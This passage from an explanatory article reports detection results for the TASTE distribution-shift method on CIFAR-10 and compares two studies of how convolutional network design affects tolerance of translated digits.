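TASTE did respond to translation when Kozyra and Reinert tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs with a ResNet-18 classifier. They used AUROC to measure how well the residual separated changed images from unchanged ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed image scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detection method | Translation | Rotation |
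|---|---|---|
| TASTE | 0.632 | 0.682 |
| Highest class probability | 0.652 | 0.701 |
| Energy score | 0.688 | 0.735 |

The other two methods use only the classifier's outputs. All three detected rotation slightly better than translation, by about 0.05 AUROC, so TASTE was no more selective here than the simpler methods. The argument for a constant residual does not apply exactly, because a ResNet-18 is not fully invariant to translation and moving a photograph within its frame cuts off part of it. The AUROC values also do not measure how much rotation or translation lowered the classifier's accuracy.

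TASTE can also miss harmful changes. Against one strong adversarial attack that changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, its AUROC was 0.433, which is below chance, while detection using the highest class probability scored 0.584. When the same attack could change each pixel by up to 8 levels, TASTE's AUROC rose to 0.758 and the other method's fell to 0.130. TASTE had the highest overall AUROC across the CIFAR-10 tests, but it was only 0.630.

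Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge that they have no simple practical test of whether a score network is accurate enough. Their guarantees concern averages, so the residual of any one image may be unreliable. The method is also slower than methods that use only the classifier's outputs. On ImageNet, a version without the Laplacian took 122 milliseconds per image, about 20 times as long as using the highest class probability.

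### Comparing the 2022 and 2026 experiments

The two experiments that gave opposite results for translation both used networks trained on centred digits, but they differed in almost every other way.

| Component | Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) | Kozyra and Reinert (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Canvas | 28×28 | 64×64, in training and testing |
| Clipping | Possible after about 4 pixels | None until about 22 pixels |
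| Convolutional layers | Two | Five |
| Pooling between layers | Max | Average |
| Head | Flattened maps, then a hidden layer of 128 units | Global average pooling, then three fully connected layers |
| Range of translations | One severity, chosen to cause errors; distance not stated | Random, with a maximum that grows by 2 pixels; largest not stated |
| Test for harm | Whether the error rate has risen by more than 10 percentage points | Accuracy and average residual at each maximum |
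| Verdict on translation | Consistently harmful | No change in accuracy |

The head is the most likely explanation, because in earlier experiments, changing only the head made a large difference to a network's tolerance of translation.

Translation distance could also matter, because Mu and Gilmer chose a severity that caused errors, whereas the 2026 test began with very small movements. But if the largest translations in the 2026 test were much larger than those used in 2022, distance would not explain why accuracy stayed flat.

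Clipping probably explains little of the difference, because Mu and Gilmer's network could classify almost all such images after training on translated digits. The large canvas may have helped the 2026 network by keeping digits away from the borders, but it would not make a flattened head invariant to translation.

Aliasing from max pooling could have made the 2022 network more sensitive to small shifts, although the 2026 network also downsampled. The number of layers is less likely to explain the difference, because adding layers to networks with flattened heads did not consistently improve their invariance when the training digits were centred.

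Neither study changed these components one at a time, so their results cannot show how much each contributed. A direct test would train both kinds of head on both canvases, with the same convolutional layers, and measure accuracy at every translation distance. If the head is the main cause, networks with global pooling should stay accurate on both canvases until digits reach the edge, and those with flattened heads should fail on both.
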